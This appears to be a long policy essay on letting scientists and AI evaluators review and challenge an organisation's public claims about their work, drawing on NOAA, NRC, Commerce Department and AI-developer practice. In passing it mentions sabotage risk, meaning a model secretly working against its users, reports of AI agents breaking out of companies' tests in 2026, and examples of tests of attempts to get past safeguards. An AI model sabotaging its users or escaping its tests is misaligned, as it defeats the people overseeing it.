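McLean lost his post as acting chief scientist in autumn 2020. He had asked political appointees at NOAA in a message to observe the integrity rules, according to *Trump fires NOAA's chief scientist* (Badash, 2020), a summary of a New York Times report. One of the appointees replied, "You no longer serve as the acting chief scientist for NOAA" (quoted by Flavelle and Friedman). Jacobs's nomination to lead the agency was still awaiting a Senate vote when the Dorian report came out. Trump nominated him again in 2025, and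 the Senate confirmed him that October.

The version of the rule in force in 2019 gave scientists a right to review and correct any official "document" that cited their work. NOAA's revised order, issued on 19 January 2021, extended this right to any official communication that relied on their analysis, as the panel had recommended, and added the sentence forbidding release without the scientist's approval. The 2024 order repeats that sentence word for word. PEER's *Science Integrity at NOAA* reports that nearly all of the 2024 text came from the old policy and criticizes the agency for adopting it without public notice.

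In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "gold standard science", and agencies began to withdraw integrity policies from the Biden years. On 4 June NOAA restored the policy that had been in place on 19 January 2021, the last full day of Trump's first term, according to the Department of Commerce's *Gold Standard Science Implementation Plan* (2025). NOAA had issued its stronger order on that day in 2021, so the scientist's veto survived the change.

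The clause is probably still in force. In September 2026, after the new Commerce order had taken effect, NOAA still listed the 2021 order as its current policy. The Commerce order lets the department's agencies keep their own policies if these do not conflict with it. It does not include a right of review, but it does not plainly forbid NOAA's. However, the department planned to revise and possibly rescind NOAA's policies, and to have alleged violations judged only through a process led by a senior political appointee. A forecaster in Birmingham's position might then have to complain to a colleague of the people who applied the pressure.

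### Three policies out of twelve

Few agencies gave their scientists a similar right before the 2023 framework. The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund's *Scientific Integrity Policies at Key Federal Agencies*, a 2021 guide, compares the policies of twelve federal bodies on about two dozen points. It grades only three on scientists' right to review and correct agency communications: the Department of Energy, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and NOAA. The other nine policies did not address the subject, and NASA's was among them despite the distorted news releases of the 2000s. NASA barred press staff from changing scientific data or its meaning, but did not guarantee its scientists a chance to spot such changes.

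The State Department's policy gave its own scientists no right of review, but it let scientists at other agencies review State Department documents that referred to their work. An AI developer could give the same right to the outside evaluators who test its models. Unless a contract requires it, these evaluators rarely see the company's description of their findings early enough to change it.

The Department of Energy had to give staff the chance to review any public communication that relied significantly on their research and to correct errors in it. Contractors had only the chance to review, a large exception because they run 16 of the department's 17 national laboratories and employ the scientists there. The EPA expected its scientists to "review, correct, and approve" the scientific content of such documents. The scientist's supervisor tried to settle any disagreement with the agency.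 If that failed, the decision went to a deputy scientific integrity official and the public affairs office, which may have written the disputed wording.

These figures are from 2021, and agencies' policies have changed since. The White House pushed agencies towards a right of review in 2023, but several have since lost their policies. The National Institutes of Health had rescinded its policy by April 2025, according to *Trump's NIH Ditches Its Scientific Integrity Policy* (Borkowski, 2025). The EPA removed its own 2025 policy, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Under President Trump's Direction, Scientific Protections Are Disappearing at Record Speed*.

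### Veto, consultation or notice

An AI developer can give the responsible scientist a veto, as NOAA does. It can instead require that the scientist be consulted, or only promise to tell the scientist what it is about to publish. The time limits in the table are proposals, because NOAA's order sets none for official statements.

| Power | If the scientist objects | Time to reply | Where it fits |
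|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | The passage stays out until both sides accept the wording | Three working days, after which a named deputy replies | One team's own results in a system card or risk report |
| Mandatory consultation | A senior person outside the press office decides and gives written reasons | Two working days | Summaries covering several teams, investor documents, forecasts |
| Notice | The statement goes out, and the objection starts a correction | An hour if possible | Urgent incident posts and answers to journalists |

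With a veto, the scientist does not have to win an argument with someone more senior, because the company must find wording the scientist accepts or leave the result out. The veto also makes a named person answerable for the description, much as US law makes chief executives certify their companies' accounts. But one stubborn or frightened person can hold up a true statement. Requiring anyone who vetoes a statement to propose alternative wording would help. Limiting the veto to the description of the work, as NOAA does, would also stop a tester from using it to bargain over the model's release.

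A strict veto also means that one absent reviewer can delay publication. Suppose a system card has 40 passages, each with its own reviewer, and each reviewer has a 5% chance of being out of reach when the card is ready, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 can reply is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, so the card would be late about 87% of the time. If each passage also had a deputy who was out of reach 5% of the time, both people would be missing for a given passage only 0.25% of the time, and the chance of a delay would fall to 1 − 0.9975⁴⁰, or about 10%. The chance would be higher around holidays, when people are away together. Even a 10% chance of delay is a problem for a company that announces a launch date before anyone has checked the card, and the remedy is to start the review earlier.

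Consultation suits sentences that no single team is responsible for. If five teams each had a veto over "the model is robust to misuse", the most cautious team would decide the wording, which may or may not be a good thing. It makes more sense to let each team veto the account of its own results and to consult all five about the summary. But consultation can become a formality. In the Dorian case, Jacobs and Roberts gave their advice twice, and it changed nothing. Written reasons for rejecting advice would at least leave a record that an overruled scientist could use in a later challenge.

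Notice is the weakest of these powers, but sometimes it is the only workable one. After a break-in, a company may need to warn its customers within the hour, before anybody has finished reading the logs. The risk is that the company will start calling every statement urgent. NOAA might well have called its statement on Dorian urgent, since the storm was still a danger to the region. But the statement came five days after the tweet it discussed, and a call to the Birmingham forecast office would have taken minutes. A company could let the press office publish with notice alone only when delay would leave someone at risk, and require a full review within a few days of publication.

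### System cards and risk reports

AI developers have written rules about who approves the release of a model. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of the same year, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided. Neither document gave testers the right to approve the paragraphs that described their tests. Actual practice may be better, because testers often help write system cards.

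Anthropic tried a more demanding form of review in October 2025, when it published a pilot report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model might secretly work against the people relying on it. The company concluded that the risk from its models was very low but not fully negligible. It published two reviews with the report, one from its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments, and one from METR, an outside group. METR agreed with the conclusion about risk but disputed parts of the argument for it. Anthropic published another sabotage risk report in February 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6.

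The two reviewers in the pilot did not need a veto to have influence, because Anthropic could not easily publish a conclusion next to two reviews that rejected it. Publishing the reviews also showed readers that people who accepted the conclusion had doubts about the reasoning, which a simple sign-off would have hidden. But the pilot was voluntary, and Anthropic could have kept the reviews to itself.

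Reviewers of this kind also do a different job from the scientists in NOAA's rule. They judge whether the evidence in a report supports its conclusion. If a test had failed halfway through and the draft didn't mention it, they might never find out, but the engineer who ran the test would notice the omission. A risk report needs both checks, and the engineer's should come first so that the reviewers don't spend weeks on an argument that relies on a wrong number.

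### When the company reviews the researchers

A company can also review and correct its scientists' papers before publication. In December 2020 Reuters reported, from internal documents and interviews, that Google had added a review for papers on sensitive topics such as face analysis and the classification of people by race or gender. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams. A senior manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommendation systems, the software that picks what users see next. They later removed all references to Google's products. In another paper, researchers softened a passage about mistakes by Google Translate after company reviewers asked them to.

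The manager who asked for a positive tone also said that this did not mean hiding the real challenges, according to Reuters. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said that month that the company supported research on AI ethics and was working to improve its review of papers. The dispute followed the departure of Timnit Gebru, a leader of Google's AI ethics team, after a conflict over a paper on the risks of large language models. Dean complained that the paper dwelt on harms without discussing efforts to reduce them. An ordinary peer reviewer could fairly make the same comment. The request for a positive tone is harder to defend, because adding evidence could not have satisfied it.

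A similar complaint came from OpenAI's economic research team in 2025. In December, WIRED reported that at least two members had left in recent months and that the company had become more guarded about publishing findings on AI's harm to the economy, such as lost jobs. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should talk about hard subjects, but that as a leading developer it should also build solutions. A spokesperson said the team did rigorous work and that the company had expanded it under its first chief economist. Neither reply identified a paper that OpenAI had held back or explained why, so outsiders can't tell whether the company changed its priorities or suppressed findings.

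Under section 8.03 of NOAA's 2024 order, a supervisor may approve or reject a research paper only on its scientific merit, not on what it implies for policy, budgets or management. A company could not copy this rule completely, because it needs some power to cut trade secrets and instructions for attacks from safety papers. But it could list the permitted reasons for changes and require reviewers to name one in writing whenever they ask for a change. A reviewer at Google could then have asked for better evidence that the translation software made mistakes, but could not have asked the researchers to describe the mistakes more kindly.

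## Raising a challenge and deciding it

Review before publication will not catch every wrong statement. An executive may misspeak in an interview, an urgent post may go out before anyone has read the logs, or an accurate account may become outdated within weeks. Someone then has to challenge a statement that is already public, and the company has to decide whether they are right.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, has a detailed procedure, the differing professional opinion programme, for staff to contest its settled technical, legal and policy positions. The programme is broader than a correction channel, which would let testers challenge only a developer's descriptions, not its decisions. But both face much the same practical problems in receiving an objection and finding someone fit to judge it.

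### Drafts and settled positions

The NRC expects staff to discuss a disagreement with their supervisors first, and an open-door policy lets them take it to any other manager. If that doesn't resolve it, an employee who helps to write or review a draft can file a formal non-concurrence against it, according to the NRC staff poster *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment*. Once the agency has adopted a position, any employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion.

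Non-concurrence is the lighter process and has no independent panel. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal NRC review, lists the participants as the submitter, a supervisor, a coordinator and the manager who approves the document. Senior readers may still hear of the objection. In a paper proposing changes to reactor inspections, for example, NRC staff told the commissioners that they had considered a non-concurrence about how inspectors decide which problems are more than minor.

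An employee who loses a non-concurrence can raise the same concern again as a differing professional opinion after the agency issues the document. AI developers should allow this too, because a tester who argued over a sentence in a draft system card and lost is probably the person who knows most about it, and a rule against reopening settled arguments would exclude them.

### Filing an opinion

NRC (2023) set out the full procedure in a directive that July. The agency has since shortened it, but the directive still gives the clearest account of the steps. The submitter fills in a form with:

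- the agency's position and the document in which it appears
- the submitter's own view, what could happen if the agency does not adopt it, and any alternatives
- a rating of high, medium or low for the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity
- the people with whom the submitter has already discussed it, or the reason why no discussion was possible
- the expertise needed to judge the issue and, if the submitter wishes, possible panel members in order of preference
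- whether the submitter wants managers to consider releasing the file to the public at the end

Submitters should leave out people's names and anything derogatory, and send accusations of fraud or misconduct to the agency's inspector general. They can fill out the form during working hours, for an amount of time agreed with their supervisor.

The programme does not accept anonymous submissions, which go to a different office. But an employee can give an unsigned form to a manager or to the programme's manager, who then files it as a surrogate and relays messages. This seems to suit technical disputes better than full anonymity would, because a panel will almost always have questions. The protection is limited, because the public can request agency records under freedom of information law and colleagues in a small team may guess who objected.

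The programme's manager, who works with the agency's Office of Enforcement, receives the form and has 10 business days to screen it. Screening excludes drafts, personnel grievances and issues the submitter has raised before, if the form adds no significant new information about them. The manager may then spend another 10 business days on "rapid resolution", which usually means a meeting between the submitter and the official who will decide the case. If they agree on a solution, the submitter withdraws the form. If the official accepts the submitter's view, the agency does not need a panel.

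### The panel, the decision and the appeal

Otherwise the agency has 10 business days to set up a panel, normally of three people, including one from the submitter's list. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, usually from another office, and cannot be the submitter's immediate or second-line supervisor. As far as possible, the panel excludes anyone who helped form the disputed position.

The panel then writes a short summary of the issues and asks the submitter to agree to it. This fixes the scope, so managers cannot substitute an easier question and the submitter cannot add new complaints halfway through. Panel members read the records, interview people and bring in outside experts if needed. The directive tells them to ignore the submitter's qualifications and possible motives. That would be a good rule for AI companies too, because an employee who dislikes the company's strategy may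 still be right about a number.

The panel has 75 business days to report, and its conclusions do not bind anyone. The head of the office that produced the disputed document, or a deputy, has another 30 business days to decide and must explain the decision in enough detail for an independent reader to follow. Together the stages come to the agency's overall goal of 135 business days:

10 (screening) + 10 (rapid resolution) + 10 (forming the panel) + 75 (report) + 30 (decision) = 135

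An employee who disagrees with the decision has 15 business days to appeal, usually to the executive director for operations, the agency's top staff official. Contractors cannot appeal. The agency aims to decide an appeal within 77 business days, so a case that includes an appeal could take 227 business days, or about 45 weeks. Whatever the outcome, the submitter must still do any work that follows from the agency's decision.

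The weak point is that the person who decides the case runs the office under challenge. That official knows the subject and can change the position, but also has the most to lose by admitting an error. The independent panel only partly offsets this, because the official can reject its report. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for disputes among its drug reviewers. According to Harrison, an FDA official who departs from the recommendation must explain why in a memo.

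The case numbers do not clearly show how well the NRC's programme corrects mistakes. Staff filed 63 differing professional opinions between 2008 and mid-2025, or between three and four a year, according to NRC's *Improving Oversight and Inspection Programs* (2025), a report to Congress. They appealed 25 of them, and one appeal changed the outcome. The agency took this as evidence that appeals were not worth the resources they used. The low success rate could mean that nearly all the first decisions were sound, or that senior officials tended to back their office heads. The report does not give the number of opinions that persuaded the first decision-maker, which would be more useful.

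### Palo Verde and the new deadlines

A case from the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona shows why the time limits matter. *NRC's Decision Making*, a blog post for the Union of Concerned Scientists (Lochbaum, 2017), describes how one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test run. The plant's licence allowed the reactor to run for 10 days with one generator. Repairs would take far longer, so the owner asked for 21 days and then for 62. The NRC agreed, and staff filed differing professional opinions against its approval.

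The agency's later goal of 135 business days is 27 weeks, and the second extension lasted about nine weeks. If someone had filed a challenge on the first day of that extension, a panel working to the later goal could have decided it as late as four months after the extension ended. A decision in the staff's favour would have come too late for this generator, though it might have improved the handling of the next one that broke. A challenge to a system card would have the same problem if it were decided after most readers had finished the card.

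Harrison's review collected more than 400 concerns from staff, managers and outsiders, and used the agency's tracking data to confirm complaints that both processes were slow. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law meant to speed up nuclear licensing, required the NRC to assess changes that would keep the effect of these disputes on its schedules in proportion to their safety significance. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) described a workshop for former commissioners, senior leaders and staff that spent one of its four sessions on improving how the agency handles differing opinions, concurrence and dealings with its lawyers.

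In its July 2025 report to Congress, the NRC announced a limit of 20 days for a non-concurrence, which had averaged 59 business days, and 30 days for a differing professional opinion. It abolished appeals. Reviewers would rate each issue with a new tool, transfer the most serious ones to other agency processes, investigate those of medium significance, and file the low-rated ones without further action.

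The agency tightened the limits again when it put the new programme into effect on 6 March 2026. It now aims to finish non-concurrences in 11 to 15 business days and differing professional opinions in 11 to 21, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). The agency handles about ten or fewer such cases a year, and staff assigned to one now work on it full time until it is finished, instead of fitting it around their normal jobs. In two trial runs, cases took an average of 7.5 business days.

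Both trials were non-concurrences, so they are weak evidence about the heavier process. The average also does not show whether the decisions were good. Freeing people from other work is probably the most useful part of the reform for an AI company, because it saves time without taking anything away from the objector.

The rating tool is riskier to copy. Whoever rates an issue as low in effect decides the case, and the 2025 plan provides no appeal. Correcting a sentence on a website takes a few minutes, so there is less reason to close minor cases than when each one could reopen an engineering decision. A developer could use ratings to decide which challenges to hear first and still answer all of them.

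The senior managers whom Harrison consulted largely agreed that the agency should keep entry to both processes open and save effort afterwards by matching the work to the importance of the issue. They did not want to copy the Federal Aviation Administration, which accepted non-concurrences only about management directives, and only for serious operational or legal concerns or substantive flaws in the process. Harrison reasoned that a valid objection helps the agency only if the person who has it files it. Some staff will not file if they expect an unfair decision or trouble afterwards.

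### Why misconduct procedures miss most disputes

Harrison also compared the NRC with the drug company Pfizer, whose system for raising concerns focused on compliance with rules. Many public and private organisations have only this kind of system. It works badly for disputes about wording because nothing can happen unless somebody has broken a rule.

NOAA's *Procedural Handbook for NAO 202-735D.2* (2011, last revised in January 2021) would require the engineer from the earlier example, whose caveat about failed test runs disappeared in editing, to name the accused, list documents and witnesses, and explain how the conduct departed significantly from accepted scientific practice. To find misconduct, a senior official must conclude on a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the accused broke the agency's code and knew or should have known it. Honest error, differences of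 scientific opinion and disagreement with a management decision do not count as misconduct.

The writer cut the caveat to shorten a paragraph, so the complaint would probably fail. Under NOAA's procedure, investigators who find an honest error can still recommend steps to restore the agency's scientific integrity, which could include putting the caveat back. But the engineer would have had to accuse a colleague first. The handbook allows 270 days for the whole process: 30 to assess a complaint, 30 to appoint an inquiry team, 90 for the inquiry and 120 for a full investigation. The Dorian case took 280 days from the first complaint to the final decision.

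Misconduct rules are strict because a finding can end a career, so the accused needs time to answer and protection from being punished for an honest mistake. An AI company will need a similar procedure for employees who deliberately falsify test results, but it should correct the public statement before it investigates the person, if it investigates at all. Promising that a correction will not count as evidence of misconduct would also help, because writers who fear for their jobs will resist corrections.

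### The Commerce Department's order

The Commerce Department's scientific integrity order of 19 August 2026 is an unusually clear example of the misconduct model because it gives a number of days for almost every stage. It provides a procedure for agencies in the department that have none of their own.

A written complaint goes to the department's scientific integrity officer, who has 14 calendar days to decide whether it deserves an investigation. If it does, the officer picks five employees for a committee: a senior chairperson, a lawyer from the general counsel's office and three subject experts, at least one of whom should come from a different part of the department. Committee members must disclose conflicts of interest before they start. The committee has up to 120 days to investigate and 30 more to report, and a majority must agree on the findings. The officer then has seven days to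 make the final determination.

14 + 120 + 30 + 7 = 171 days

The total could be longer, because the order sets no deadline for the officer to form the committee. Complaints about people who work directly under the Secretary or Deputy Secretary go instead to the inspector general, who has no deadline under the order. This is a sensible safeguard, since the officer reports to the Deputy Secretary. In other cases the officer screens the complaint, chooses the committee and makes the final decision, so the procedure offers no alternative to a complainant who doubts the officer's independence. Employees whom the department disciplines can appeal through its grievance process, but the order gives complainants no similar right.

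The order handles honest mistakes better than most misconduct rules. It excludes them from research misconduct, along with differences of opinion, but section 7.03 requires the department to correct scientific information that is wrong because of an honest mistake and to notify the appropriate audiences. However, a complaint has to identify each person alleged to have broken the rules, so the order provides no simple way to report an error on a web page when nobody is to blame.

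| Procedure | What the judges ask | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC differing professional opinion, 2023 | Is the agency's position sound? | Head of the office responsible, after a panel's advice | 135 business days (about 189 calendar days) |
| The same, from March 2026 | The same, with effort matched to safety significance | A manager at the appropriate level | 11 to 21 business days |
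| NOAA misconduct handbook | Did someone break the code, and should they have known? | A senior official, after an inquiry and a panel | 270 calendar days |
| Commerce order, August 2026 | Did someone commit misconduct or breach scientific integrity? | The scientific integrity officer, after a committee's report | 171 calendar days |

Until this year, the NRC's procedure was slower on paper than the Commerce Department's, even though it did not have to establish anyone's guilt. Choosing the right question does not make a procedure fast unless the organisation also sets aside people to answer it.

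All of these time limits except the NRC's new ones are far too long for AI. If an employee had challenged OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack on the day it appeared, 21 July 2026, the final determination under the Commerce Department's limits could have come as late as 8 January 2027, 171 days later. The outside investigators published their analysis 36 days after that first account. In 171 days, a developer that released a new model every six weeks would have released four, and hardly anyone would still be relying on the system card in dispute.

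### What AI developers have published

The rules AI developers have published for raising concerns are closer to the misconduct model than to the NRC's. OpenAI's policy does not include misleading public statements among its examples, and it leaves the review to the compliance team. In 2024, the company also announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors.

Anthropic's rules are more specific about who hears a complaint. Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, staff could report suspected breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who regularly updated the board on substantial cases. Reports about the officer's conduct could go to board members. The channel did not cover misleading statements that broke no rule in the policy. The officer also helped approve releases, so might have had to judge a complaint about a system card that had supported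 the officer's own decision.

Google's general code of conduct covers Google DeepMind's staff and provides a helpline for reporting violations. Meta has a similar arrangement, and employees can use either helpline anonymously. US law requires the audit committee of a listed company's board to have a procedure for anonymous complaints about accounting, so Google's parent company and Meta both have a route from ordinary employees to the board. The law does not require that route to cover complaints about safety claims, so employees have a clearer path to a director if they think the accounts overstate revenue than if they think a system card overstates a safeguard.

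The Future of Life Institute gave Google, Meta and Anthropic full marks for letting employees report wrongdoing safely. It did not rate whether anyone has to check a disputed claim, or by when, so the scores make these companies look further ahead than they are. The low scores for OpenAI and xAI are more informative, because a company that does not clearly protect such reports is unlikely to have a good procedure for deciding them.

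California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the models trained with the most computing power from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. The largest of these developers must also let employees who work on such risks report violations anonymously, give the reporting employee monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. These employees can therefore report a materially misleading public statement about catastrophic risk even if company policy doesn't list it as a ground for complaint.

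However, the law doesn't cover most of the disputes that a correction channel would handle. It defines catastrophic risk as the possibility that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption would probably cover the engineer's missing caveat. A monthly update is also slow for a statement that readers will act on this week.

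### A procedure measured in days

A company could do much better by having its panel decide a narrower question than any of these procedures covers. The panel would compare a published sentence with the records and decide whether the sentence would materially mislead an informed reader. It would not decide whether the model is safe, whether the release was wise or whether anyone misbehaved.

The objector should have to point to a record that casts doubt on the sentence, and the company should then have to produce its evidence. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the company should lose because it chose to publish the claim as fact, whereas a person accused under the misconduct rules should be cleared. In the engineer's case, a third of the runs failed, so the test may not show whether the model helps attackers. The panel could rule that this evidence does not support the company's claim that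 the model gives no meaningful help, without finding that the model is dangerous.

The NRC's panel is a better starting point for choosing judges than the Commerce Department's committee, because the objector has a say in its membership. Three people are enough: one the objector chooses from a standing list, one the publishing team chooses, and a chair from a part of the company with no stake in the product. The list could include outside evaluators who have already signed confidentiality agreements. Unlike the NRC's panel, this one should make binding rulings on the disputed sentence, subject to appeal. That authority is acceptable because the panel cannot stop a release, so the worst result of a mistaken ruling is an overcautious sentence.

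An official outside the communications, legal and product departments should receive the challenge but should not decide it. The time limits below are illustrative.

| Time since filing | What happens |
|---|---|
| Start | The objector sends the exact sentence, where it appeared, the record that contradicts it and suggested new wording |
| 4 working hours | The official confirms that the channel covers the claim and asks colleagues to stop repeating it if someone could come to harm by relying on it |
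| 1 working day | The team that published the sentence accepts new wording or sends its evidence |
| 2 working days | If the two sides still disagree, the official appoints the panel and frees its members from other work |
| 5 working days | The panel rules in writing, with reasons |
| 7 working days | Deadline for either side to appeal |
| 10 working days | An independent board member, with a technical adviser from outside the company, decides the appeal |

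Most challenges should end on the first day, because a team that sees the log will often fix the sentence. Five days for the rest is ambitious but plausible. The NRC's trial cases averaged 7.5 business days, even though reviewers had to consider a whole document's technical position. The official could also accept challenges through a surrogate, as the NRC does, and the panel would need to know only what the records contained.

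The NRC recently chose to drop its appeal, which had added months and rarely changed anything. This process should keep the appeal because it would add at most five working days and would take the case outside the management chain for the first time. Employees may also trust the panel more if they know a director will see its reasoning. The board member should receive a list of all challenges, including those that ended on the first day, since several small corrections to the same team's claims could point to a larger problem.

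Some disputes will take more than a week to settle. If 300 attempts to get past a safeguard were small variations on ten prompts, a statistician may need time to work out what the test supports, and the testers may have to run it again. The panel can still rule on the fifth day that the records do not yet support the claim. The company would then replace it with a weaker one, and could restore the original if a new test supported it.

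## Publishing the correction or the disagreement

After a successful challenge, the company still has to send the correction to the people who believed the original claim. It also has to decide whether to disclose challenges that fail or that experts cannot resolve. A developer should settle these choices in its rules, because the press office would otherwise make them and may have written the disputed claim.

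### Five possible outcomes

The table includes an attached dissent, which is a disagreement published together with the statement it disputes.

| Outcome | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Silent edit | Typing errors that could not change a reader's view of a risk | Outsiders who notice it may suspect worse |
| Dated correction on the same page | Any material error the company accepts | Only later visitors see it |
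| Correction sent to recipients | Claims that customers, regulators, investors or evaluators may have acted on | The company needs a record of who received the claim |
| Attached dissent | Qualified people still disagree after the review | The company may use it to avoid fixing a plain error |
| Statement in a personal capacity | The company rejects the challenge, or the dispute is about policy | The objector usually cannot show the evidence |

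Even a disclosed change can look like a silent edit. In the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third level, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the promise was no longer in the policy. A spokesperson called the 2023 text outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic had kept the old versions online, and a marked-up PDF linked from its version history discussed the change, but the main history did not explicitly mention it, so readers of that page could easily have missed it. The company also said its current policy set thresholds for ASL-4, though the original promise had covered more than thresholds. Obsolete disclosed its own changes more openly, in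 a note at the top of the article explaining what the author had revised after publication.

A useful dated correction quotes the old wording, gives the new wording and the reason for the change, and states whether any decision relied on the error. The FDA commissioner's apology for the plasma claim did not include the new figure. For long documents, the company can keep each version online with a list of changes. METR (2026) did this with its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, publishing versions labelled 11 February and 3 March, each with an appendix on the differences between them. METR (2026) did the same in May for part of another Anthropic report, and said it expected the company to update the public text as the second version anticipated.

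A correction posted on a web page doesn't reach people who have already read the page. Suppose, for illustration, that a system card's readership halves every week. A correction posted after one week would reach half of the card's eventual readers, and one posted after a two-week appeal would reach a quarter. The company has to send the correction to the earlier readers, or at least to those it can identify, such as customers, regulators and the journalists its press office briefed.

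### Microsoft's test in India

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Some OpenAI employees believed that the test had used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. A Microsoft spokesperson denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Later that month the company reversed itself and confirmed that small tests of Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the joint board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, although it approved them later.

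The correction came only after a former employee spoke on the record to a national newspaper. Microsoft's denial was a public claim about safety, and the people who ran the tests could probably have checked it in an afternoon. A press office that must answer the same day can say it is still checking.

The doubts came from people at OpenAI, but Microsoft made the false statement, so an internal channel at OpenAI could not have corrected it. Companies that jointly review a model's safety could let each other's staff file challenges to statements about the shared work.

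### Speaking in a personal capacity

An employee who loses a challenge may still want to tell the public that the company is wrong. NOAA's 2024 order, which the agency has since replaced with its 2021 version, had separate rules for findings and opinions. Section 5.03 let scientists speak freely to the press and the public about findings from their official work. Scientists didn't need approval to answer journalists in speech or by email, but they still had to protect non-public information. Section 5.05 also let them voice views that went beyond the findings, for example on policy or management, if they made clear that these were their own and not those of NOAA or the Commerce Department. They could mention NOAA only as one of several biographical details, and NOAA committed to posting disclaimers for them to use.

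In the case of the engineer's missing caveat, that a third of the runs failed would be a finding, and that the company should have delayed the launch would be an opinion. An AI developer can copy the rule on opinions fairly easily. Some employees of leading developers already argue on public forums that the race to build superhuman AI should stop, though companies generally expect to approve interviews. The rule on findings is harder to copy because test results are usually confidential. Without it, the engineer could publicly criticise the launch but could not mention the failed runs that support the criticism.

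A company could let employees who have objected through the channel without success say publicly only that they worked on the test, that they dispute the company's description of it, and that the company rejected their objection. This would reveal no data, but a journalist or regulator would know what to ask about. A disclaimer that the views are personal would be less useful for senior staff, because few readers would treat a post by a company's head of safety as a private opinion.

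### The UK Statistics Authority

An independent body can speak for objectors so that they don't have to speak for themselves. The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official figures, answers to Parliament, not to ministers. Anyone can complain to its regulatory arm, the Office for Statistics Regulation, that a politician has misused a number. If the complaint has merit, the authority or the office can say so in a public letter.

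In January 2024 the British government announced that it had cleared the "legacy backlog" of asylum claims made before 28 June 2022. Officials had reviewed them all, but about 4,500 complex cases still had no decision. Two opposition politicians complained, and Robert Chote, then chair of the UK Statistics Authority, replied in a published letter later that month. He thought an ordinary person would take "cleared" to mean that no cases remained, and that some people might feel misled.

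The authority cannot make a minister withdraw a claim, so it relies on embarrassment, which can work because journalists and members of Parliament quote its letters. In Chote's case, both sides accepted the figures but disagreed about what a reader would take a word to mean, so his approach would suit a word like "robust" in a system card. But the government had published the number of undecided cases, whereas outsiders who doubt a system card usually have nothing to check it against.

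### Confidential, dangerous and disputed findings

A company can withdraw a sentence without publishing the evidence against it, so confidentiality is rarely a good reason to leave an error in place. If an engineer's logs would reveal how the company trained its model, the company can keep them private and still say that a software fault made the test inconclusive.

Readers also need to know whether the omissions matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the redacted information was not important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. A developer's correction could include a similar statement, agreed with the objector, who is well placed to know whether it is true.

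Security-sensitive findings are harder to publish. Suppose a company has announced that a safeguard stops a certain kind of attack, and a tester then finds a way around it. A detailed correction would help attackers, but leaving the claim in place would mislead customers who depend on the safeguard. The company can take down the claim at once, warn those customers in confidence, repair the safeguard and publish the details on a date fixed at the start. Researchers who find flaws in other firms' software often work this way and commonly allow 90 days. Without a date, a company could postpone the correction indefinitely by saying that the details are still too dangerous.

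Experts sometimes disagree about what a test result means. In the earlier example, 300 attempts to get past a safeguard all failed, which puts the success rate below about 1% if the attempts were independent. Suppose they were 30 variations on each of ten prompts. One statistician thinks the variations differed enough to count separately. Another thinks all 30 versions of a prompt would succeed or fail together, so the test amounts to ten attempts. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05 then gives an upper bound of about 26%. The right bound may well lie between the two, and a panel has no reason to publish only one expert's view.

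An attached dissent works well here. The company could publish the 1% bound, and the second statistician could add a short note giving the 26% bound and the reason for it. Readers would see that the dispute is about independence and that a new test with more varied prompts could settle it. The note should appear on the same page as the claim, and its author should be able to remain unnamed. The company should be free to answer the note but not to edit it. Anthropic did something similar when it published METR's criticisms alongside its pilot risk report. A miscount should be corrected rather than handled with a dissent, so if the logs show four successful attacks and the card reports three, the company should change the number.

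### Outside evaluators' right to publish

Outside evaluators can publish what staff cannot, but only as far as their contracts allow. In July 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in a survey that it reported outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", wording that would let it omit many findings. In September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken out of several companies' tests, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence".

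*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters article carried by the Indian Express, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating for strict editorial control over evaluators' reports on 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve the full text of reports and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information.

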